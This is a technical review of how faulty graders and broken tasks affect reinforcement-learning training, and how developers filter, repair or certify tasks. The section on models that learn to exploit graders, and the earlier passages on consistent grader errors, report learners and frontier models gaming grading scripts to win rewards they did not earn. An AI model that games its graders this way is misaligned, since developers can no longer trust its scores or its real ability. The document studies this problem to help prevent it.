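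Relaxing a solve filter mostly adds tasks that waste compute, at least at first. The screening solver found no answer to these tasks that the graders would accept, so a learner of similar ability will rarely find one either. A stronger learner might find one, but if the grader is faulty, that answer could be wrong.

### Random grading errors

Researchers have studied the effect of wrong rewards by deliberately corrupting a grader. They have mostly tested wrong scores on sound tasks, not admitting broken ones.

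Suppose a grader accepts a wrong attempt with probability *f*, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability *n*, the false-negative rate. A correct attempt then scores 1 − *n* on average and a wrong one scores *f*, so the gap between them is

1 − *f* − *n*

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors shrink the learning signal, before any rescaling within the group, by a factor of one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. This factor is 0.9 when both rates are 5% and zero when both are 50%. In between, training still pushes in the right direction on average, but more weakly.

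Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested 25 combinations of the two rates. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and corrupted the test results during training. They scored the model on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. The table gives the highest average reward for nine of the 25 combinations.

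| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The model scored 0.487 before training and reached an average peak of 0.900 with a correct grader. The reward drops far below 0.900 only when both error rates are high. Each figure is the best score of a single run, except 0.781, which averages the best scores of two runs, so the small differences mean little.

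A run with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives did better than a run with those rates reversed, 0.896 to 0.878. Plesner and colleagues warn against concluding from this that false positives are worse, because of how they added the errors. For each group of attempts, they made one random decision about whether to add false negatives and another about whether to add false positives. Adding false negatives turned every pass in the group into a failure, and adding false positives turned every failure into a pass. If they added both, passes and failures swapped.

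Either decision alone makes all the scores equal, so the group provides no training signal about correctness. If *a* and *b* are the two rates, the signal is intact with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), reversed with probability *ab*, and absent otherwise. These probabilities stay the same if *a* and *b* are swapped, so we can't tell from the grid which error does more harm.

With both rates at 50%, a quarter of the groups give the right signal, a quarter give the reverse, and half give none. The model still improved to 0.781 because the experiment left one penalty uncorrupted, a deduction for answers without a properly marked code block. Some of the improvement was therefore probably in formatting.

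Other evidence suggests that false positives are somewhat worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on grading errors, describes a coding experiment that kept the gap at 0.3 and varied the mix of errors. The trained model scored 20.8 with no grading errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Errors that a learner can exploit

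A learner can't exploit random errors, because no behaviour makes them more likely. But a faulty program usually makes the same mistake in the same circumstances, and the learner can discover those circumstances.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied grading errors using sums of decimal numbers, which a program can grade perfectly. Their models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, initially got about 20% of the sums right and reached about 90% after training with a correct grader. They then repeated the training with graders that each consistently made one kind of mistake.

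Consistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The models learned to get around the rule and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. This works only if the model can produce some answer the grader accepts. Egashira and colleagues point out that a grader that rejects every answer in one subject gives the model no signal in that subject. An impossible task has the same effect.

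Consistent false positives did more lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models learned to produce them. After about 50 training steps, nearly every attempt passed and accuracy stopped improving. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer halved the range of accepted errors, yet made the final result worse. This narrower rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it seems to have pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

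Other graders accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for correct grading. To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues measured whether attempts containing a given phrase were more or less accurate than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase tended to make accuracy collapse if the phrase was associated with less accurate attempts. If it was associated with more accurate ones, accuracy usually levelled off. When a phrase was rare and associated with less accurate attempts, the models tended to stop using it before it did harm.

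A grader's average error rate before training therefore poorly predicts how much damage the grader will do. A developer would also need to know which behaviour the errors reward and whether the learner is likely to find it.

### From wrong scores to broken tasks

Neither experiment is exactly like admitting broken tasks. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly in one round could be scored correctly in the next, whereas a broken task has the same fault every time. The errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* were consistent, but they affected every task, and most training sets also contain sound tasks that penalise the shortcut.

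Egashira and colleagues also tested switching between a faulty grader and a correct one. Where the faulty grader caused a plateau, using the correct one in one step out of ten was mostly enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. Where the faulty grader caused a collapse, they had to use the correct one every second step to prevent it. In most cases, the model kept the behaviour that the faulty grader rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work.

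Sound tasks should therefore limit the harm from loose graders, provided the faults differ from task to task. But a builder that writes thousands of graders may repeat the same weakness in many of them. One shortcut could then work on a large share of the training set, which is closer to the conditions that caused plateaus and collapses.

The gap formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of wrong answer keys. A wrong key rejects every correct attempt, so *n* is 1 and the gap is −*f*. If 10% of tasks have wrong keys, and each wrong key matches 10% of wrong attempts, the average gap over the whole set is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.89, so training should still mostly favour correct answers.

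Experiments with faulty questions support this estimate, though only for some models. Gupta and Joshi describe *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were actually right, so the true drop may be somewhat larger.

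The survey also covers *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), in which researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when they inverted only 30%.

Loose tests can do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe training on Python problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The reward during training was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the undeserved rewards did not grow over 800 steps. The model apparently found no shortcut that worked often enough for it to learn.

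### Why the same fault is worse on hard tasks

Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the learner's attempts are correct, 9% of the accepted attempts are wrong. That share rises to 61% if 6% of attempts are correct, and to 91% if only 1% are. It rises because harder tasks produce fewer correct attempts, while the grader still accepts the same fraction of wrong ones.

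Data on public tests, the few example tests that come with a programming problem, show this effect. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of these tests with the true correctness of programs written by two models. The figures below are for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The last column follows from the other two because the public tests never reject a correct program.

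| Problem set | Wrong programs that the tests catch | Wrong programs among those that pass | Correct programs among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 91.3% | 20.7% | about 25% |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.2% | 24.0% | about 25% |
| TACO | 87.9% | 64.5% | about 6% |

The tests reject about 90% of wrong programs on each of the three sets. On TACO, most programs that pass are still wrong because the model rarely writes a correct one.

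Xu and colleagues argue that training should treat a failed test as reliable evidence that an answer is wrong, and a pass as inconclusive. Their method makes failed attempts less likely and never directly rewards a pass. For Qwen3-4B, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks, from 46.9% to 52.9%. Ordinary GRPO with the same incomplete checks raised it to 48.9%, so training that rewarded passes still helped, but less than their method did. The two methods also differ in other ways, and the comparison has no run with complete tests, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from rewarding wrong answers that pass.

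When a pipeline uses a model's most common answer as the answer key, the key is also more likely to be wrong on harder problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on 73% of the much harder AIME 2024.

Most scores can be correct even when this problem is present. In another experiment from the survey, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the scores were correct. Most attempts were wrong and disagreed with the majority, so they correctly received 0. Suppose three attempts at the log task report 36, which is wrong, and the other five give five different wrong counts. The five zeros are correct, but the three attempts reporting 36 each get an advantage of +1.29, so all the positive signal goes to a wrong answer.

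These errors can grow if the model keeps producing its own labels. In one such run, the share of correct scores fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Fixed answer keys prevent this growth, but any keys that were wrong at the start stay wrong.

### Repairing tasks before training

The most direct evidence on broken tasks comes from the artificial websites of Zhang and colleagues. They counted a task as feasible if a search program could find a sequence of actions that completed it. Repair raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 90.7% in the first three rounds, and eventually to 94.8%. Because the repair process used the same kind of search, the researchers also replayed a sample of repaired tasks themselves and could complete 91.7% of them.

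A small web agent with fewer than ten million parameters was trained on 350 of the sites. With all the checks and repairs, it completed 58.7% of the tasks on sites it had not seen. Without the feasibility check, only 75.6% of the tasks were feasible, and the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%.

The benefit partly carried over to other benchmarks. Training on the repaired sites with a reward only for finishing, rather than on the unrepaired sites, raised success from 29.6% to 37.2% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 38.9% to 48.5% on MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks. On a selection of harder WebArena tasks, the rise from 12.4% to 14.7% was within the margin of error.

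Zhang and colleagues also put individual faults back into repaired sites and trained the agent again. Faults that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, wasted compute and also reduced the agent's success more than any other kind, although they were less common than faulty content such as an invalid price.

The training method probably explains why. Eight equal failures produce no learning signal in GRPO, but Zhang and colleagues used PPO, which compares each attempt with a predicted result. That prediction relies on the instruction and the visible page, and a shop whose order button does nothing can look just like one that works. If the network predicts a 60% chance of success and the attempt fails, PPO treats the agent's correct steps towards the order as mistakes. The main experiments also gave partial credit for progress and deducted a little for each step, so failed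 attempts at an impossible task could receive different scores.

Impossible tasks should harm a group-scored language model with all-or-nothing rewards less than they harmed this agent. The comparison also does not show what a filter would achieve, because a filter only removes tasks. Repair turns broken tasks into sound ones, so the agent had more useful tasks to practise on as well as fewer harmful ones.

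### Models that learn to exploit graders

A learner that occasionally gets undeserved passes can learn to look for weaknesses in its graders. Gupta and Joshi report that this happens most readily when honest work earns little reward. That is the case on very hard tasks, so a loose grader is riskier on a task the learner almost never solves than on one it usually solves, and riskiest on an impossible task.

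Later models can learn to exploit the grader from earlier solutions. In one experiment from the survey, researchers trained six models on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which exploited the grader, and then applied reinforcement learning. Two of the six began exploiting the grader within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the recordings also learned to exploit it, but their real performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The samples are too small to show that the recordings made exploitation more common, but the results suggest that a few bad examples can make it more damaging. Selecting recordings by true success instead of the grader's score removed the behaviour learned from them.

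Wrong rewards can also damage abilities that the training did not target. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with an uncorrected faulty grader, its score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

It is uncertain how large the risk is for the most capable agents. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grading errors on long agent tasks. The evidence on those tasks comes from testing finished models and graders. In one such test, 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%.

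Better graders reduce the problem. The survey describes a project that tightened its graders and cut exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no change in how often models completed the tasks properly. But when a language model writes tests to close loopholes, the tests can reject correct solutions too, and the task may then reward nothing. In another project, 61.9% of such tests rejected the known correct solution.

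## Can a task be certified before anyone has solved it?

A solve filter uses a successful attempt as evidence that a task is sound. A developer with other evidence of soundness can keep some tasks that the screening solver fails. Some ways of building a task provide part of that evidence before any model attempts it.

### Planting the answer

In a subset-sum puzzle, the solver gets a list of numbers and a total, and has to find numbers in the list that add up to the total. A builder can guarantee that a puzzle has a solution, without having to solve it, by choosing a solution first. For example, the builder picks 8 and 13, which add up to 21, then mixes in 3, 4 and 10 and publishes the list {3, 4, 8, 10, 13} with the total 21.

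The grader adds up the submitted numbers and checks that they come from the list. It should not compare them with the planted answer, because 3 + 8 + 10 also makes 21.

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short program that produces such puzzles at any size. At difficulty 1, the list has 12 numbers and 4,096 subsets. At difficulty 5, it has 28 numbers and about 268 million subsets, but checking an answer takes at most 27 additions.

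Planting guarantees that a task has a solution, but the task may still be easy. The program draws each number from the range 1 to 50, so 28 of them add up to about 714. The 268 million subsets share roughly 700 possible totals, which is more than 300,000 subsets per total on average. A simple algorithm can find a subset with the required total in thousands of steps. The search stays hard as the list grows only if the numbers grow too.

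The instruction can also be inconsistent with the grader. If the instruction omits the rule that each number may be used only once, 4 + 4 + 13 looks like a valid answer, but the grader rejects it. If the grader collects every whole number in a response, a solver who writes "8 + 13 = 21" fails because the grader counts the 21 as part of the answer.

In the log task, the builder plants the answer by writing a script meant to damage exactly 37 entries. If the script picks 37 times at random from 1,000 entries without checking for repeats, it will pick some entry twice in about half of the logs, and the stored count of 37 will be too high. Counting the damaged entries in the finished log would avoid this error.

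### Computing the answer with code

When an answer is hard to plant, the builder can write a program that computes it. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small Python environments that generate puzzles at five difficulty levels, turn them into questions and grade the responses. One environment asks for the cheapest path through a grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down:

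```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The path with the lowest total, 24, runs down the left side and along the bottom. The program finds it by working out the lowest total for reaching each cell in turn. A model that reasons in words has to keep track of all those sums, so it may often get puzzles wrong even when it can write a correct program to solve them.

The program applies one rule to every puzzle, but the rule may be wrong. Suppose the builder's program always moves to whichever of the next two cells has the lower number. On this grid it follows the path 2, 5, 1, 6, 2, 7, 2, stores 25 as the answer, and rejects the correct answer, 24. It runs without errors and gives the same result every time, so a test run does not expose the mistake.

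He, Weir and colleagues rely on a model to catch such mistakes. It reviews the code first, then sample questions at each difficulty level. An environment that fails gets one revision and a second review. Claude then attempts the puzzles, and the pipeline removes any environment whose solve rate doesn't fall significantly as the difficulty rises. This also removes environments that Claude never solves at any level.

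So ReSyn does require some success in each environment, but not on every puzzle. An environment that Claude usually solves at level 1 and never at level 5 can pass, and its level 5 puzzles can enter the training set unsolved. The easy puzzles provide evidence about the hard ones because the same code grades both. This evidence is limited, though, because the faulty path program would be right more often on small grids than on large ones. Its solve rate would therefore also fall with difficulty, and it could pass the test.

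The pipeline started from about 100 keywords with eight environments each, and 418 environments survived. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on them raised its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 65.9 to 75.2. In a separate comparison, training with graders written in code improved the BBH score by 14% over the starting model, while training on model-written solutions improved it by 4%. That supports the idea that a model's code is more reliable than its worked answers.

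### EvoEnv: five layers, three reviews and a solve requirement

The subset-sum program comes from EvoEnv, a system in which one model writes environments and trains on them. EvoEnv starts from ten seed environments and puts each new one through five layers of automatic checks. The faults in the last column are illustrations.

| Layer | What it requires | A fault it would catch in the subset-sum program |
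|---|---|---|
| 1 | The code can be parsed and has the expected parts | There is no grading function |
| 2 | Generating, displaying and grading a puzzle all run, at several sizes | The program crashes on long lists |
| 3 | The same random seed gives the same puzzle and answer | The shuffle ignores the seed |
| 4 | Different seeds and difficulties give different puzzles | Every list is {3, 4, 8, 10, 13} |
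| 5 | The grader accepts the stored answer and rejects altered or malformed ones | Any list of numbers passes |

The faulty path program would pass all five layers because it is consistently wrong. EvoEnv therefore adds three reviews by the same model, which is given the source code, sample puzzles, stored answers and grading results. A single rejection keeps the environment out of training. The review results do not affect the reward for writing environments, so training does not directly teach the model to write code that passes its own reviews.

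To test the reviews, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 examine 79 environments that had already passed all five layers. It judged 35 (44%) faulty. One review by the small model in training found about a third of the faulty environments. Three reviews with the single-rejection rule found 88% of them and wrongly rejected about 11% of the correct ones. Of the 44 environments the reviews accepted, GPT-5.4 considered 4 faulty. These numbers are approximate because the counts for the three-review rule don't quite add up to the stated 35 and 44, and GPT-5.4 reviewed each environment only once.

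The reviews were weakest at spotting a value that the program uses but the question never mentions. This weakness is serious because a more capable solver still can't make up for the missing information.

EvoEnv's last major check is a solve filter. The learner makes one attempt at each of eight new puzzles from the environment, and EvoEnv admits the environment only if some attempts succeed and some fail. Shi and colleagues expect this to remove the faulty environments that the reviews miss, but it removes only those on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The faulty path program gives correct answers on some grids, so it would probably produce mixed results and be admitted.

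The filter also caps difficulty at a level that depends on the learner. If the learner solves 5% of an environment's puzzles, EvoEnv rejects the environment 66% of the time. At 1%, the rejection rate rises to 92%, even though the code could grade these puzzles correctly. Shi and colleagues say they want environments that remain too difficult for the model, yet EvoEnv drops the ones the model never solves.

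The cap rises during training because EvoEnv tests new environments on the current learner. In one run, the learner's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments got harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. But the algorithm never retries environments it rejected earlier. A developer could admit an environment at a low difficulty setting and raise it later, since the same code grades both settings.

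On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length, EvoEnv raised the average over eight benchmarks from 72.4 to 74.8. Training on a fixed public set of mathematics problems lowered the average to 64.8, and training on fixed, hand-written environments lowered it to 69.2. Two of the largest gains, 5.0 points on science questions and 4.2 on programming, come from single evaluation runs. Every EvoEnv run used both the reviews and the eight-attempt filter, so the results don't show how much either contributed.

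### Writing the solution before the task

Puzzles suit these methods because a short program can define the whole problem. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) applies a similar idea to office work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes a blueprint with the solution steps, the facts they need and some misleading material. The pipeline then builds the databases from the blueprint.

In the main example, a purchasing manager asks whether "our APAC vendors" are hitting the mark this quarter. The planned solution selects his metals suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region, calculates their share of on-time deliveries and compares it with a target in a separate policy table. The database also contains a decoy target of 85% for a different measure, and the delivery log shows only 50 rows per page, although 96 rows are relevant. The pipeline runs the solution steps on the finished database and finds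 that 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, against a target of 90%.

This guarantees that the database contains the necessary information and that the planned steps lead to the stored answer, but not that the question implies those steps. The question mentions neither metals nor delivery times, and the agents see only the question and the environment. An agent could reasonably count every supplier in the region and may get a different figure. Noronha and colleagues check for other equally defensible answers, but one of their ways of making tasks harder is to leave more out of the question, which also makes other readings more likely.

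A second example, about schools, seems to contain a mistake. The task is to find which schools fall short of an 85% target for evaluations completed on time. One school completed 20 of 24 evaluations on time, which is 83.3%, but the percentage stored in the same row is 84.6%. The stored solution uses 84.6% to get a shortfall of 0.4 points. An agent that divides the two counts gets 1.7 points, which is outside the grader's tolerance of half a point. Unless this is only a misprint in the paper, computing the answer from the finished database did not prevent the error, because the database is inconsistent.

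Some candidate tasks looked difficult only because they were broken. Before repair, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored below 0.3 on average on 57% of 350 tasks, or about 200. After three rounds of repair and removal, it scored that low on 39% of the remaining 280, or about 109. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to about 143, even though there were fewer tasks overall.

People then inspected every remaining task to confirm that the answer was reachable, that no decoy blocked every route to it, and that the grader matched the question. The roughly 109 hard tasks are therefore good evidence that a model can build sound tasks that a stronger model usually fails, but not that automatic checks are enough. Grading open-ended answers also still depends partly on model judges.

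### Planted bugs and formal statements

A builder that inserts a bug into working software, as in the repair tasks of Wolf and colleagues, already has a repair that passes the tests. SWE-smith is an earlier project of this kind. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes it as creating test failures across Python codebases.

The tests for a planted bug are less likely to require an arbitrary name, like the get_annotation function in SWE-bench Verified, because the functions they call usually already exist in the code. But they may still pass a repair that fixes only the tested cases. If a model writes a bug report for the solver, the report may describe the wrong symptom. If the container includes the project's version history, the solver can copy the original code without finding the bug.

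Formal mathematics offers a very reliable grader but no guarantee that a task has a solution. In a proof language such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, accepting correct proofs whatever method they use and rejecting incorrect ones. It could grade a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although nobody has found one.

The checker only confirms that the proof matches the formal statement, which may not mean what the builder intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero. The equation (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore false in Lean when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, because the left side is 5, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A builder that overlooks this can write an impossible task. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem, because they make any conclusion provable.

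Unlike a planted puzzle, a formal statement doesn't come with a solution, only a grader that checks proofs. If no model proves the statement, it may be hard or false. A developer can sometimes tell which by also accepting a proof that the statement is false.

### Checking only that a task runs

Research tasks may have no correct answer to plant. *ML-AutoResearch* has GPT-5 build machine-learning problems, each with a dataset, a working baseline program and a script that scores any improved version. GPT-5 then attempts each new task once, and the pipeline accepts the task if the run ends without an error and with a finite score, even if GPT-5 doesn't beat the baseline. If the run fails, GPT-5 either repairs the code using the error log or rewrites it from scratch, and the pipeline tries again.

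Of 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset and 359 never produced a working environment, which left 555 tasks. Cai, Saeidi and Behl then collected up to 256 GPT-5 attempts at each task.

| Result of GPT-5's attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently beats the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes beats it | 185 | 33.3% |
| Produces valid solutions but never beats it | 123 | 22.2% |
| Produces no valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

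A filter that required GPT-5 to beat the baseline would have discarded the last two groups, 195 tasks in all. The paper takes these groups as a sign that the collection extends beyond what GPT-5 can do. That is plausible for some of the 123, but for others the baseline may already be about as good as the data allows, and the check does not show that an improvement is possible.

The 72 tasks look more suspicious because a valid solution doesn't have to be good, and the solver starts from a working baseline. When up to 256 attempts produce nothing valid, a technical fault seems more likely than a hard research problem. According to the paper, scoring timeouts and unstable containers interrupted some attempts. A finite score is also weak evidence that the script measures the right thing, since a script that scores a model on its own training data returns one too.

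The unsolved tasks contributed little or nothing to training. The learners imitated GPT-5's recorded attempts, which filtering cut from about 34,000 to 17,000. One filter keeps attempts that do well relative to others at the same task. Another keeps only attempts that beat the baseline, and it gave the best results in the paper's comparison. Under this second filter, none of the 195 unsolved tasks supplies an example, because the pipeline requires success when it selects attempts, even though it doesn't when it selects tasks.

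Reinforcement learning could use more of these tasks. Their scores are numeric rather than pass/fail, so two attempts that both fall short of the baseline can still get different rewards. The 123 tasks with valid solutions could therefore provide a training signal even if no attempt beats the baseline. Cai, Saeidi and Behl name reinforcement learning as a next step but have not tried it.

### Reading the failed attempts

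When every attempt at a task fails, the way the attempts fail can help show whether the task is broken. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a collection of 4,567 terminal tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 built from sources such as Stack Overflow questions. Each task has a reference solution that passes its tests, and the tests fail if the solver does nothing. If every attempt fails, a separate model reads the instruction, the tests, the record of which tests failed and the logs of the attempts. It labels the task either too hard or flawed, and the pipeline removes only the flawed tasks.

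One flawed task asked for a script that archives a set of projects and writes a report. GPT-5.4 tried it five times, and every attempt failed the same two tests with identical errors. Most attempts passed all the other tests. The instruction described the report's contents in plain language, but the tests required specific names and values.

| Part of the report | What the tests required | What the five attempts wrote |
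|---|---|---|
| Name of the success count | archived_successfully | successfully_archived |
| Name of the skip count | skipped_oversized | skipped |
| Status of an archived project | ok | success or archived |
| Name of an archived project | cli-tool.zip | cli-tool |

The reference solution passed because the same model had written both it and the tests. Shen and colleagues had also asked the builder to check its own instruction for ambiguity, but this consistently failed, which they attribute to the builder treating its own choices as obvious. The separate judge has no memory of building the task, and it has the failed attempts as outside evidence.

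The judge found 94 flawed tasks, about 2% of the collection. Shen and colleagues don't report how many always-failed tasks it examined, so we don't know what share of those were flawed. They also don't compare its verdicts with human judgments.

This method probably works best on tasks that a solver has nearly completed. In the archiving example, the attempts got far enough to write reports, which differed from what the tests expected in the same places. If the archiving had been so hard that no attempt produced a report, both tests would have failed because the file was missing. The logs would then have contained no evidence about the names, and the judge would have had to find the mismatch by comparing the instruction with the tests. On the hardest tasks, the method therefore has little advantage over an ordinary review.

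Partial credit can make some unsolved tasks useful, but it doesn't show whether they are sound. SETA rewards an attempt mainly for the share of tests it passes. This raised the share of tasks where rewards varied across attempts from 49% to 86%. On the archiving task, no attempt could be expected to pass the last two tests, but attempts that passed different numbers of the other tests would still get different scores.

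### Comparing different solvers

*CalibForge* (2026) tests terminal tasks while the builder is still working on them. In each round, several solvers attempt the task in separate containers, and the builder uses the results to decide what to inspect and revise. One version uses a pool of different models, and another compares a stronger solver with a weaker one.

| Stronger solver | Weaker solver | What the builder looks for |
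|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | A shortcut, or a task that is too easy |
| Passes | Fails | Presumably nothing, since this is the pattern expected of a hard but solvable task |
| Fails | Passes | Leaked information, random behaviour or a misleading instruction |
| Fails | Fails | Whether the task is solvable, fully specified and correctly graded |

Only a comparison of two solvers can reveal the result in the third row, where the weaker one passes and the stronger one fails. This result suggests a fault in the task, because difficulty alone should not favour the weaker model. It can also happen by chance. If the stronger solver passes a sound task 60% of the time and the weaker one 30%, a single independent attempt by each will produce this result 12% of the time.

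Comparing a stronger solver with a weaker one loses its value on very hard tasks, because both almost always fail. If the stronger solver passes a sound task 2% of the time and the weaker one 0.5%, both fail in more than 97% of rounds. With five different models that each pass 2% of the time, all five still fail in about 90% of rounds. The builder must then judge from the task itself whether the task is hard or broken. That means reviewing its own work, which failed in SETA.

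Revision can also lower a task's difficulty. A builder that revises tasks until some attempts pass and others fail may simplify a sound task that every solver has failed. The simpler version is easier to confirm, but the harder one is lost unless the builder saves it.

### Holding tasks for a later model

A developer who can't tell whether an unsolved task is sound can store it and try again with a stronger model. SETA does part of this by keeping its too-hard tasks in the public collection. But Shen and colleagues left out tasks that were too difficult for the base model when they chose 560 for training, so their training results provide little evidence about the value of keeping the hard ones.

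*ML-AutoResearch* was well placed to run such a test. After collecting attempts by GPT-5, it added attempts by the newer GPT-5.4 to the training data for its largest learner. It does not report whether GPT-5.4 beat the baseline on any of the 195 tasks where GPT-5 had failed to do so.

How much a retest recovers depends on how hard the tasks were for the current solver. If that solver passes a sound task once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. A successor three units more able on the logistic scale would pass about 2% of the time and have a 27% chance of at least one success in 16. Most such tasks would therefore stay in storage for another round, along with the impossible ones.

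Stored tasks can also break. In one of SETA's sample tasks, the test script downloads the software that runs the tests if the container lacks it. If the download address changes before the retest, every attempt will fail, however good the new model is. Rerunning the reference solution before the retest would catch this and take little compute. If tasks are stored publicly, a later model may also pass because it saw the task and its solution in training.

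Retesting a task becomes more informative as models improve, while failed attempts and comparisons between solvers provide weaker evidence as tasks get harder. But a retest can confirm that a task is valid only once some model can solve it. For a planted puzzle with a verified instruction and grader, the developer already knows that the task is valid, so the retest only has to show whether the new learner succeeds often enough to learn from it.

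## Which error matters more when each model trains the next?

A developer going through a discarded pool has to decide about tasks that may be either sound or broken. Let *s* be the chance that a task is sound, *V* its training value if it is, and *H* the harm it does if it is broken. Keeping the task pays when

*sV* > (1 − *s*)*H*

or, equivalently, when *V*/*H* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. *V* is the value left after paying for the attempts, and *H* includes the compute that a broken task wastes.

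The two example pools were 27% and 3% sound. In pool A, keeping the discarded tasks pays only if a sound hard task is worth about 2.8 times the harm of a broken one. In pool B, it has to be worth about 37 times as much. (Both figures use the unrounded shares.)

### What broken tasks and extra attempts cost

If broken tasks only waste compute, and the attempts at each task use an amount *C*, a sound task must be worth more than *C*/*s*, before subtracting compute, for a net gain. That threshold is 3.8*C* in pool A and 38*C* in pool B.

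Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the company Mechanize of about $2,400 in compute per task during training. At that price, pool A would yield one sound task for every $9,000 of compute and pool B one for every $90,000. A new task costs $200 to $2,000 to buy, plus the same $2,400 in compute, so buying new tasks is cheaper than using either pool, provided most new tasks are sound.

But a developer can give up on a task long before spending $2,400. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that one long attempt at a software task costs $0.10 to $1. Sixteen more attempts would then cost $1.60 to $16 per task. About 7.3% of pool A's discards would pass, so each recovered task would cost $22 to $220. In pool B only 0.7% would pass, so each would cost $220 to $2,200, about the price of a new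 one. If an attempt costs $10, each recovered task would cost about $2,200 even in pool A.

Graders that accept wrong answers change the result more. Suppose a sound task is worth 5*C* before costs, and a task whose grader the learner exploits cancels the value of two sound ones. The table gives the average net gain from training on one discarded task, in units of *C*.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
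| No broken task rewards anything | +0.33 | −0.87 |
| The learner exploits 5% of the broken tasks | −0.04 | −1.35 |

A few exploitable graders are enough to remove the gain in pool A. The share should start low but may rise as learners improve. So a developer who reopens an old pool for a much stronger model should expect more real solutions and more undeserved passes.

### A model of several generations

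No one appears to have run an experiment that tracks both kinds of error through several generations of models. A simple mathematical model can show when each would matter, but its numbers are assumptions.

On the logistic scale, suppose a learner gains from tasks within three units of its even-odds point, where it passes roughly 5% to 95% of attempts. If sound tasks fill that whole range, the successor is 1.5 units more able. If they fill only part of it, the gain shrinks in proportion. Suppose also that a filter keeps every sound task below its halfway point and none above. Starting from an ability of zero, three policies then lead to these abilities:

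| Policy | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model rescreens all old discards, one success in 16 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| The first model screens once, one success in 16; the developer deletes the discards and adds no tasks | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| The newest model screens each time, and all four answers must agree | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

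Under the first policy, a false rejection only delays a task's use. The original model's limit is 3.1, so it discards a task of difficulty 4, but its successor's limit is 4.6, so it accepts the task. The delay does no harm here, since the original model would have passed the task less than 2% of the time and could not have learned much from it.

Under the second policy, the limit stays at 3.1 while the learners improve. Each learner has fewer useful tasks than the one before, and progress stops at an ability of 6.1, where even the hardest remaining tasks are too easy. The third policy never stops progress, but its limit is always 1.7 units below the screening model's even-odds point. Every generation lacks most of the tasks it could learn from, and by the fifth successor the shortfall has grown to 5.9 units.

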